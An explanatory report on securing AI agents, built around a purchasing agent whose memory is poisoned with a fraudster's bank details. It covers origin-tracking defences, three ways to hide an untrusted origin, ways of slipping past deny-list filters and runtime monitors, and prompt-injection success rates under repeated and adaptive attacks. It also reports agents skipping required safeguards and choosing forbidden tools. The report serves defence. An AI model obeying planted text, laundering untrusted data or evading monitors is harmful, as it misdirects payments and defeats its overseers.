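Software outside the model labels each note with a trust level when the agent saves it. The label depends on where the information came from, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outsider, and never on claims made in the text itself. A note based on several sources gets the lowest trust level among them. A summary that combines the clerk's instructions with a supplier's email is therefore trusted no more than the email.

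Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the software checks the origin of the value that matters most. If that value came from an untrusted note, the action can go ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user gives fresh approval for that exact action. The approval works once and covers a particular tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment.

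#### How TMA-NM handles the false bank detail

When the purchasing agent saves the fraudster's account number, the software labels the note untrusted because its content came from an outsider. When the agent later proposes paying the bolt supplier's invoice to that account, the software checks the number against the company's supplier register and with the supplier's bank. Neither links the number to the supplier, so the software blocks the payment unless the clerk approves it.

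If the supplier really had changed banks, the accounts department could verify the change and update the register. Once the bank had also confirmed the account, the payment could go ahead without another approval. The two sources must be independent, so two copies of the same register would count as only one source.

Fresh approval is the weakest part of this arrangement because a hurried clerk might approve the fraudster's account. The approval screen should show that the account number came from an email and display an instruction to call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

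#### Three ways to hide an untrusted origin

An attacker can try to make untrusted information look as if it came from a more trusted source, which Louck calls laundering. The agent may do this unintentionally when it summarises an email in its own words, because the summary looks like the agent's own knowledge and may lose its link to the email. TMA-NM gives the summary the same trust level as the email.

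A trusted tool can also return false information from an attacker. Suppose the purchasing agent enters the fraudster's account number into the company's payment form, and the form returns a supplier record containing that number. The number still came from the fraudster, even though a trusted tool returned it. TMA-NM therefore marks a tool's output as untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted. A lookup to confirm an account must start from trusted information, such as the supplier's name in the clerk's request.

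Finally, an attacker can send several emails that give the same account number, and a system that counts matching notes might treat them as confirmation. TMA-NM counts only independent trusted sources, so emails from outsiders add no support, however many there are.

#### What the tests found

Louck tested TMA-NM and three other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies. The table compares ordinary memory attacks with attacks that used one of the three methods of hiding their origin. The last column shows how often each system carried out a legitimate action based on outside information without first asking for confirmation.

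| Defence | Ordinary attacks succeeded | Hidden-origin attacks succeeded | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging a note's content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking what a note came from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the defences had the same 68% rate as no defence, so they gave no protection against hidden origins. But Louck built simplified versions of the rival approaches. The simplified single-session information-flow control assumed that everything already in memory was trustworthy, so it could not have stopped any of these attacks. The table is therefore good evidence for keeping origin labels on memories, but it does not show how finished products would rank.

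TMA-NM also blocked every attack in a test with Mem0, even though Mem0 rewrites notes as it stores them. Without a defence, half of the attacks succeeded. The agents completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions in that test, both with and without TMA-NM.

Confirmation lets agents act on useful outside information. When Louck removed the confirmation step from TMA-NM, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 96% to 77%. The clerk has to approve the payment whenever the company lacks two independent sources, which could become tedious if it has many new suppliers.

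#### When the protection can fail

TMA-NM works only if the software labels origins correctly. A company might trust its mail tool and mistakenly label every email the tool delivers as trusted, which would let the fraudster's note through. The sources that confirm a value could also be compromised. In Louck's tests, attacks failed with one compromised source but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations stopped those attacks, so a company might require three for its largest payments.

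Identifying which note influenced an action can also be difficult. An agent might assemble the account number for a payment from fragments in several notes, and the software might fail to connect the payment to its untrusted sources. Louck suggests attaching labels to individual values to reduce this problem.

Louck also used a program to check every possible state of a small model of the system. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and required two confirmations. None of its 3,270 reachable states broke the security rule. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result to larger systems, but Louck doesn't claim a complete computer-checked proof for them.

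TMA-NM doesn't block biased answers either, so a false note about which bolts the company prefers could still influence what the agent recommends and therefore what a clerk orders.

#### How MemLineage differs

MemLineage also restricts sensitive actions that rely on untrusted memories. It signs each memory and links it to the material the agent had in view when writing it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the material influenced the memory. A memory inherits an untrusted label from that material only if the link's weight is above a chosen threshold.

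This can fail after repeated summarising. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage ignores that link, and if the note has no other strong links, it treats the note as trusted.

Giving every link full weight prevents this failure but marks more harmless notes as untrusted. The agent might also save a note without recording any links. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on such notes, but in Ouyang and Hou's analysis it also blocked an email the user had asked for in an earlier session.

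If the purchasing agent proposes paying a fraudster's account and a trusted bill gives the correct one, MemLineage can substitute the correct number and let the payment proceed. Ouyang and Hou tested this on six banking cases from AgentDojo, using an agent they had deliberately made vulnerable. All six attacks succeeded without a defence. The substitution stopped all of them and raised the number of user tasks completed from two to four out of six. Six cases are too few to establish a reliable rate, and the researchers supplied the trusted bills themselves.

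### How to find and remove a poisoned note

Suppose the bolt supplier complains in April that nobody has paid its invoice. The company should first stop the agent from making payments based on its memory, and keep a copy of the memory store for investigators. If each note has a recorded origin, the investigators can trace the wrong account number to the agent's note and from there to the email of 2 March.

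Investigators then need to find everything derived from that email, such as a record of a payment to the new account or a later summary of the supplier's details. They could follow MemLineage's links from the original note to both. They should also check other notes based on messages from the same sender, since the fraudster may have planted more than one.

Investigators can quarantine all these notes, so that the agent can't retrieve them, while staff check them against the supplier register. Staff can then delete the false notes and rewrite any summary that mixes true and false information. They also need to block the agent's access to the fraudulent email, or it might read the email again and recreate the note, as some models in Leong's tests did with the false compliance rule.

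When a note is deleted, MemLineage keeps the record of it and adds a signed entry identifying the note and the reason for its deletion. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide evidence.

Linking a new note to everything the agent had in view will catch more poisoned notes, but also many harmless ones. This is probably the better choice for clean-up, because staff can restore a harmless note from quarantine, while a missed poisoned note could cause another bad payment. Ouyang and Hou did not test how completely their links would identify derived notes.

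A company without such links could restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, and Sharma suggests keeping logs that would allow this. Restoring the copy from 1 March would remove the false account number and everything derived from it, but also every true note the agent had saved since then. To choose that date, the company would first have to work out when the false note entered the memory.

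## Why does the same agent behave differently each time?

After staff delete the false account number from the purchasing agent's memory, they might give it a test invoice to check that it now pays the right account. A correct payment would be reassuring, but the agent could still act differently the next time it received the same request. The variation comes partly from how software picks each word of the model's output, partly from the computers that run the model, and partly from changes in what the agent reads.

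### Sampling

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random, choosing likelier tokens more often, a process called sampling. If the purchasing agent has just read a bill with an unusual total, the model might give a 70% probability to the token that begins a payment and 30% to the one that begins a question to the clerk. The agent would then pay the bill in about seven runs out of ten.

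A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If the odds are 70 to 30 at a temperature of 1, they become about 84 to 16 at 0.5 and 60 to 40 at 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the agent should pay every time.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that two sampled answers to the same coding request may differ only in a variable name or solve the problem in entirely different ways. Developers accept this partly because randomness can help. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that one coding model solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0. A stronger model did about equally well at 0 and at its usual 0.2.

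### Rounding that depends on server load

Even at a temperature of 0, the same request can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this mainly to rounding.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

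A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. The purchasing agent's request might join a large batch when the server is busy and a small one when it is quiet. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one scores higher.

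Thinking Machines argues that the result of a calculation changes only when the batch of requests being processed together changes. The batch depends on how many other people are using the server, which a customer can neither see nor control. Many engineers had blamed the chip's processors for finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because a chip that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

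To measure the effect, the company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 seconds after some tuning. The engineers had put little effort into speed, so the slowdown could shrink further. Only whoever runs the servers can install the remedy, so a company that rents access to a model can't use it unless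 the provider offers it.

### Changes in what the agent reads

A clerk may type the same request on Monday and Tuesday, but by Tuesday a supplier may have changed its web page, the invoice service may have stopped responding, or the agent may have saved new notes. ASD's ACSC warns that such changes make an agent's actions harder to reproduce even when the prompts look identical. The provider may also replace the model with a newer version, which could change the agent's behaviour on every task.

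Memory can carry variation from one session into the next. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of an agent memory system six times at a temperature of 0. The scores varied only slightly around an average of 78.3%, and some of the variation came from borderline decisions about what to write to memory. If the purchasing agent saves a note about a supplier's late deliveries in one run but not in another, its later sessions will start from different information.

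### How small differences grow

An agent makes many choices during a task, and each is a chance to depart from what it did before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent has a 98% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it repeats the whole path is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

Over 100 steps, the chance falls to about 13%. Once the agent makes a different choice, it also reads different tool results, so it may face decisions that never arose in the earlier run.

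Real runs usually diverge much sooner than this calculation suggests. Bjarnason and colleagues had agents repair 500 real faults in open-source software. They tested every combination of three models, two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings ten times on each fault, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median point of divergence was the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at a temperature of 0, so removing the deliberate randomness only delayed the divergence.

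One of their examples shows how much a split can matter. An agent had to add a function to Django, a toolkit for building websites. In two runs at a temperature of 0, its written reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole folder, found the right place and succeeded. The researchers chose this case because it is striking, and many early differences probably don't affect the result.

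Other studies find that runs diverge early. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, traced 60% of the differences between runs to the first two steps. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested agents that place medical orders, and in three of its four set-ups the median run diverged at the first action.

### Consistent outcomes and consistent paths

The purchasing agent sometimes reads the mail before looking up an invoice and sometimes does the reverse. The company may not care about the order as long as the agent pays the right amount. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of paths.

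Their outcome score depends on p, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs of a task or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

One score compares the mix of actions in two runs' paths, and another compares their order. The order score counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides that by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the mail, looks up the invoice and pays, then swaps the first two steps in the next run. The mix score is 1 because the actions are the same, but the order score is about 0.33 because two of the three positions have to change.

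Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench, running each task five times. GAIA consists of general questions that require searching the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer service representative, with a fixed set of tools for changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but that setting was not available for the reasoning models.

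In the latest figures from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents scored 0.55 to 0.87 for consistency of outcome, 0.77 to 0.90 for consistency in the mix of actions, and 0.58 to 0.78 for consistency in their order. Agents therefore tend to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. An early version of the paper reported lower outcome scores because an error in the formula gave zero to every task that did not end the same way in all five runs.

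An agent that reliably fails can score high for outcome consistency. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80, higher than most of the others. A pass-or-fail score can also hide varied behaviour. *Same Patient, Different Order* reports 38 cases in which repeated runs placed different medical orders but all received the same verdict, and in 36 of those cases every run failed.

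An agent's consistency depends heavily on the kind of work it does. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency score was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The purchasing agent's payments resemble τ-bench's airline tasks, while its searches for new suppliers are more like GAIA. Over the two years of model releases the researchers studied, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so later ones may do better.

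On a scale from 0 to 1, Yagubyan measured an average consistency of 0.87 for the choice and order of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. For payments, the arguments matter more than the order because they include the payee and the amount, so two runs that call the same payment tool can still send different sums to different accounts. Vague requests made the arguments 28% less consistent than structured ones did.

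### Succeeding every time

A company that pays thousands of invoices needs an agent that succeeds repeatedly. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. They run the task more than k times and work out how often a random selection of k runs would contain only successes. If the purchasing agent handles a test invoice correctly in 8 runs out of 10, there are 56 ways to pick three successful runs and 120 ways to pick any three:

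pass^3 = 56 ÷ 120 ≈ 47%

An average success rate doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. Imagine two agents that each succeed in 80% of runs on a set of ten invoices. The first always gets the same eight right, so its pass^3 (the average chance of handling an invoice correctly three times in a row) is 80%. The second has an 80% chance on every invoice in each run, so its pass^3 is 0.8³ ≈ 51%. A company could give the first agent's two difficult invoices to a clerk, but it wouldn't know which of the second agent's payments to check.

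Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured pass^k, the share of tasks completed in all k attempts, for agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of individual runs and completed 61.2% of tasks in all three runs. If every task had been equally difficult for it, the second figure would have been about 35%, so most of its failures must come from tasks it fails repeatedly.

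The researchers then changed the conditions to find out what makes agents unreliable. The table shows the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

| Change | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove randomness from the model | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Remove randomness from the model | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| Remove randomness from the model | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
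| Clarify the instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Clarify the instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Clarify the instructions | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Change the screen's appearance | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Change the screen's appearance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Change the screen's appearance | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove randomness by setting the temperature to 0 and using the kind of fixed-order arithmetic that Thinking Machines recommends. This helped two of the three small models and made the third worse. All three still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, probably because the computer they were operating did not behave the same way each time.

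Clearer instructions helped all three of the stronger models. The researchers took the clarifications partly from the code that scored the test, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent exactly what the code checked for. A clerk can give clearer instructions by naming the invoice and the amount instead of asking the agent to "sort out the bolts".

Developers can also train models to vary less. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) rewarded models for taking similar actions on repeated runs, which significantly reduced the variation. But as the paper points out, an agent can be consistently wrong, so such training must also reward correct results.

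### Repeatable does not mean predictable

An agent can be non-deterministic without being unpredictable, and vice versa. Unpredictability means that people can't tell in advance what the agent will do. The purchasing agent, for example, might word its emails differently every day but always pay the right account. This kind of variation is normal. In Yagubyan's tests, fewer than 5% of written outputs matched exactly, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order.

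A perfectly repeatable agent, on the other hand, might always pay a bill when the clerk writes "settle this invoice" and always query it when the clerk writes "pay this invoice". Nobody would notice the difference until someone tried both wordings. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, several models did much worse on GAIA. Most of the leading models coped well on τ-bench, where an agent has only a few suitable tools to choose from, however the customer phrases the request.

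An agent's name can affect its behavior. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that conversations between agents went in different directions from one run to the next, even at a temperature of 0. Each run gave the agents new names, and the researchers attribute the variation partly to such initial differences. The cosmetic screen changes shown in the table had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

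Repeatability would still help after an incident. If the purchasing agent always responded the same way to the same material, an investigator could give it everything it had read before a bad payment and confirm that it made the payment again. The investigator could then find the email responsible by removing one email at a time until the payment changed, but still wouldn't know how the agent would respond to a slightly different email.

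Variation can help people predict mistakes. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models answered 200 questions repeatedly, taking an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different paths in ten runs. They were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took one or two paths, but only 41% to 65% where they took four or more. The purchasing agent could prepare a payment three times and consult the clerk if the results differed. This would do little against a poisoned memory, though, because all three attempts could retrieve the same false account number.

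### What variation costs security

When an agent behaves differently each time, investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. Suppose an email makes the purchasing agent pay a fraudster in one run out of 20. An investigator who replays the session once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct payment and may wrongly conclude that the email was harmless. The replay also needs the web pages, tool results and memory from the day of the payment, so the company must have saved them.

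Normal behaviour is also harder to define. ASD's ACSC recommends building a baseline of an agent's usual behaviour, then raising an alert or pausing the agent when it departs from that baseline. A baseline that specifies the exact order of the purchasing agent's steps will cause false alarms over harmless changes, but one that allows any order will miss a payment made before the invoice check. The mix of actions gives a somewhat steadier baseline than their order, with scores of 0.88 and 0.82 respectively in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. But a payment to a fraudster can involve the same actions as a genuine one, with only the account number changed.

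Variation also makes a single passed test weak evidence that an agent is safe. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the coding model M2.7 twice on the same 980 tasks at a temperature of 0, and 113 of them (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. The same happened on 12.7% of 820 tasks for another model, GLM-5. The purchasing agent might ignore a forged email in its only test and still obey the same email an hour later.

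This variation also makes comparisons between agents less reliable. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated their whole test ten times, an agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Mehta calculated that ranking models by a single run puts them in the wrong order 29.3% of the time. These were tests of ability, but the results of security tests on agents vary in the same way. If a company tests the purchasing agent once before an update and once after it, and successful attacks fall from 12% to 10%, the update may have made no difference.

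## Can fixed rules govern behaviour that varies?

The purchasing agent might word the same email in fifty ways and reach the same payment by a dozen routes. Nobody can write a rule for every route in advance, but a rule about payments doesn't have to mention the routes. How well the rule works depends mainly on whether the company puts it in the prompt, in a filter that inspects text or commands, or at the point where an action takes effect.

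### Rules in the prompt

Suppose the company tells the agent in its instructions not to pay more than $500 without a manager's approval. This makes an unapproved payment of $800 less likely but not impossible, because the software still picks each token by probability, and everything else in the context, including a supplier's urgent email, also affects those probabilities.

The remaining chance can be large. Some models in Uppala's tests often chose forbidden tools despite such instructions, and the agents that Ma and colleagues tested often skipped required safeguards.

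A rule written in the prompt is still useful. An agent that knows the payment limit will usually ask for approval instead of proposing a payment that other software then refuses. The prompt is also often the only practical place for instructions that are hard to check, such as being polite to suppliers.

### Rules in a filter

A filter is a separate program, so the model can't ignore it. The usual kind is a deny list, which blocks anything that matches a forbidden word or pattern. Suppose the bolt supplier gives the company a confidential 12% discount. To keep the discount secret from competitors, the company blocks every outgoing email that contains "12%" or "discount".

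The agent could still write "about an eighth off", or give the list price and the price paid and let the reader subtract. The company can add these to the list, but it can't tell when the list is complete. Even without an attacker, an agent that varies its wording will eventually use a phrase nobody listed if it writes enough emails. The filter would also block a harmless email about a 12% tax.

Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness, since many different commands can delete a file. Such a list catches the most common forms of a mistake with little effort, but it can't guarantee that the mistake won't happen.

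An allow list avoids the problem. The company could let the agent send competitors only a standard request for a quote, with blanks for the part number, quantity and delivery date. A program can check that an email fits this form, however the agent wrote it. But the agent then can't answer a competitor's question about the bolts' coating, so a clerk has to.

### Rules at the point of action

The company could instead build the $500 limit into the payment service, which would refuse any request above the limit unless its own records showed a manager's approval. The service would apply this rule in the same way even if the agent had misread the bill, obeyed a forged email or sampled an unlikely token. This works because each payment has one payee, one amount and one currency, however it is described in words.

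The rule blocks every unapproved payment, but the agent's variability still affects how often the rule has to intervene. If the agent proposes one such payment a year, nobody will notice the rule, but if it proposes ten a day, the manager will have a lot of refusals to deal with.

Some proposals for regulating agents now depend on this distinction. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest a standard way for banks to state and test what an agent can do. On platforms where staff build their own agents, they want forbidden kinds of action to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". They also define a level of autonomy at which an agent acts without real-time approval and software must block any action outside the agreed limits.

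A rule at the point of action enforces only what it states. Three payments of $400 to the same supplier all pass a $500 limit. If the company wants to limit the total, the payment service has to remember earlier payments. With a limit of $500 per supplier per day, it would work like this:

| Proposed payment | Already paid today | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0 | $300 | Pay |
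| $150 | $300 | $450 | Pay |
| $100 | $450 | $550 | Hold for approval |

The agent could still spread the payments over several days. A weekly limit would catch that but would send more ordinary payments to the manager.

### Rules that depend on meaning

The rule "Pay only genuine invoices" is much harder to enforce. A real bill for 500 bolts and a false one can have the same supplier, amount and account number. A bill is false if nobody ordered the bolts or they never arrived. The payment request doesn't show whether the bolts were ordered or delivered, so no check on the request alone can tell the bills apart.

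The company can replace the rule with one that software can check. For example, the payment service could require every invoice to match a purchase order and a delivery record. This would stop many false bills, but it would also hold up a genuine bill for legal advice, which involves no delivery. And it would let a false bill through if someone in the warehouse had recorded a delivery that never happened.

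Rules about purpose raise the same difficulty. The company might allow the agent to look up a supplier's contract "only to settle a dispute", but the lookup is the same whether the agent is settling a dispute or preparing a message to a competitor.

An accounts program that behaved identically every day could not tell whether an invoice was genuine either, so non-determinism isn't the cause here. Companies used to leave such judgements to people, and an agent now makes some of them. Software can enforce the limits on amounts and accounts, but within those limits a person or a model still has to judge whether the invoice is genuine, and both make mistakes.

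### What a monitor can enforce

Monitoring a program as it runs cannot enforce some rules, even when their meaning is clear. The computer scientist Fred Schneider explained why in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and runtime enforcement for agents do. Such a monitor has a record of the current run so far, but no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

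A policy, in his definition, is a test that the set of all a program's possible runs either passes or fails. If Π is that set and σ is one run in it, a monitor can enforce a policy P only if P has this form:

P(Π) is true exactly when P̂(σ) is true for every run σ in Π

P̂ is a test that applies to one run at a time. It has to meet two further conditions, because the monitor must decide during the run:

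- If P̂ rejects the steps taken so far, it must also reject every way of continuing them.
- If P̂ rejects a run, it must already reject the steps up to some particular point in that run.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all these conditions a safety property. Informally, it requires that some identifiable bad thing never happens. "No payment above $500 without approval" qualifies, because any run that violates it does so at a specific step, and no later step can undo the violation.

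The rule "Every payment must have an entry in the ledger" fails the first condition if the agent pays before writing the entry. The rule is broken between the two steps, and the monitor can't determine whether the agent is about to write the entry. The company can instead enforce the rule that no payment may go out until the ledger has an entry for it.

The rule "Pay every approved invoice eventually" fails the second condition. However long the agent has waited, it might still pay tomorrow, so the monitor can never conclude that the rule has been broken. Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. After a customer pays, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

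Adding a deadline solves only part of this. "Pay every approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, since the violation happens at the end of the thirtieth day. But a monitor prevents violations by blocking actions, and it can't block the passing of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The purchasing agent's monitor can prevent outgoing payments, but it can only observe the passing of time and the arrival of email. Late payment therefore needs another remedy, such as an alert on day 25 so that a clerk can pay the bill.

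The company can run several monitors of this kind at once. The agent can then take a step only when all of them permit it, so together they enforce every rule. One team can write the payment limit and another the rule about ledger entries.

### Why one run cannot reveal every leak

Information-flow rules are the most important group of rules that a monitor can't enforce. Suppose a clerk asks the purchasing agent to look for cheaper bolts. The agent checks the current supplier's confidential discount and asks a competitor for a quote only if the discount is small. One day it sends the competitor a plain request to quote for 500 bolts.

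The email contains no price, so a filter would pass it. Yet a competitor who understands the agent's habit can infer that the company's present discount is small. The email reveals this only if the agent would not have sent it had the discount been large, and the record of this run does not show what the agent would have done in that case. The rule "competitors must learn nothing about the discount" therefore cannot be checked one run at a time, so no monitor of the kind Schneider describes can enforce exactly that rule.

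Blocking more actions can even create a leak. If the agent emails the competitor every Monday regardless of the discount, the emails reveal nothing about it. But if a monitor starts blocking the email whenever the discount is above 10%, the competitor can infer from a missing email that the discount is high. This can't happen with a payment limit, since refusing an extra payment never causes an excessive one.

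A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that rules out the leak. Schneider's example is that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent rule would be to send no email for the rest of a session once it has looked up a confidential invoice. Whether an email can go out then depends on whether the agent looked up the invoice, and no longer on the invoice's contents.

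The labels in FIDES and DSCC are conservative rules of this kind, so they also stop some harmless work. Schneider points out that the strictest rule, which permits nothing, would be perfectly secure. In practice, a company has to decide how much harmless work to give up for a rule that software can enforce.

The stricter rule still has to cover every way the agent can send information. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be obvious and others hidden deep in the system. The purchasing agent could reveal the discount through a web search or in the reference text of a payment. The monitor must also run where the agent can't alter the monitor's records.

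His result applies only to monitors that watch a program as it runs. A tool that analyses the program's code beforehand can reason about all its possible runs, and may be able to prove that none of them leaks. This is feasible for a short, hand-written program but much harder for an agent whose decisions come from billions of numbers inside a model.

### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

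Where no rule at the point of action is available, the company depends on the agent usually behaving well, and has to measure how often it doesn't. If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With a success rate of 1%, one forged email will probably do nothing. Ten give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and 100 give:

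1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A fraudster can send 100 emails in an afternoon at almost no cost, so a failure rate that looks low in a test report may be far too high for an agent with access to money.

The same formula shows how little a clean test proves. Suppose the company tries 300 forged emails on the agent and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

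0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the company can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n clean runs is 3 ÷ n. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Even if all 300 test attacks fail, attacks could still have a success rate of just under 1%, and at that rate an attacker who sends 100 emails will probably get through at least once. To be 95% confident that 100 emails have at most a 5% chance of producing a successful attack, the company would need about 5,800 tests in which every attack fails.

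A published attack success rate of zero needs the same care. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.3%. The Decoder adds that the zero result applies only with auto mode on. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

### When the attempts are not independent

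Real attempts differ from the formula in two ways, with opposite effects. First, some attacks are much better than others. If an email fails because the model recognises that kind of trick, the same email will probably fail again.

An early test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed this effect. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI used hostile text to try to make the agent do five things, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each attack.

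If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Averages hide differences between tasks. Four attacks that always work eventually and one that never does would also average 80%. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately, because a ransom demand matters far more than a harmless email. For the purchasing agent, the rate for payments to strangers would be more useful than an average that included calendar entries.

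Later tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan benchmark results for a model released in late 2025. The other recent figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which covers a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The tests used different attacks, so the rows are not a fair comparison of the models.

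| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7,124 runs. The model did worst when it operated a graphical interface, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. An agent like the purchasing agent, which works through tools rather than a screen, seems to benefit most from this progress.

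#### Attackers who learn

The second difference is that attackers adapt. The formula treats p as fixed, but a person who studies the model can raise it. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing them on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and testing them on others. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, although they were not designed for them.

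Attackers who adapt also undermine the zero-failure calculation. The 95% bound applies to future attacks only if they resemble the ones in the test. A company could run 3,000 old attacks without a single success and still learn little about an email that someone writes next month after finding out which earlier ones failed.

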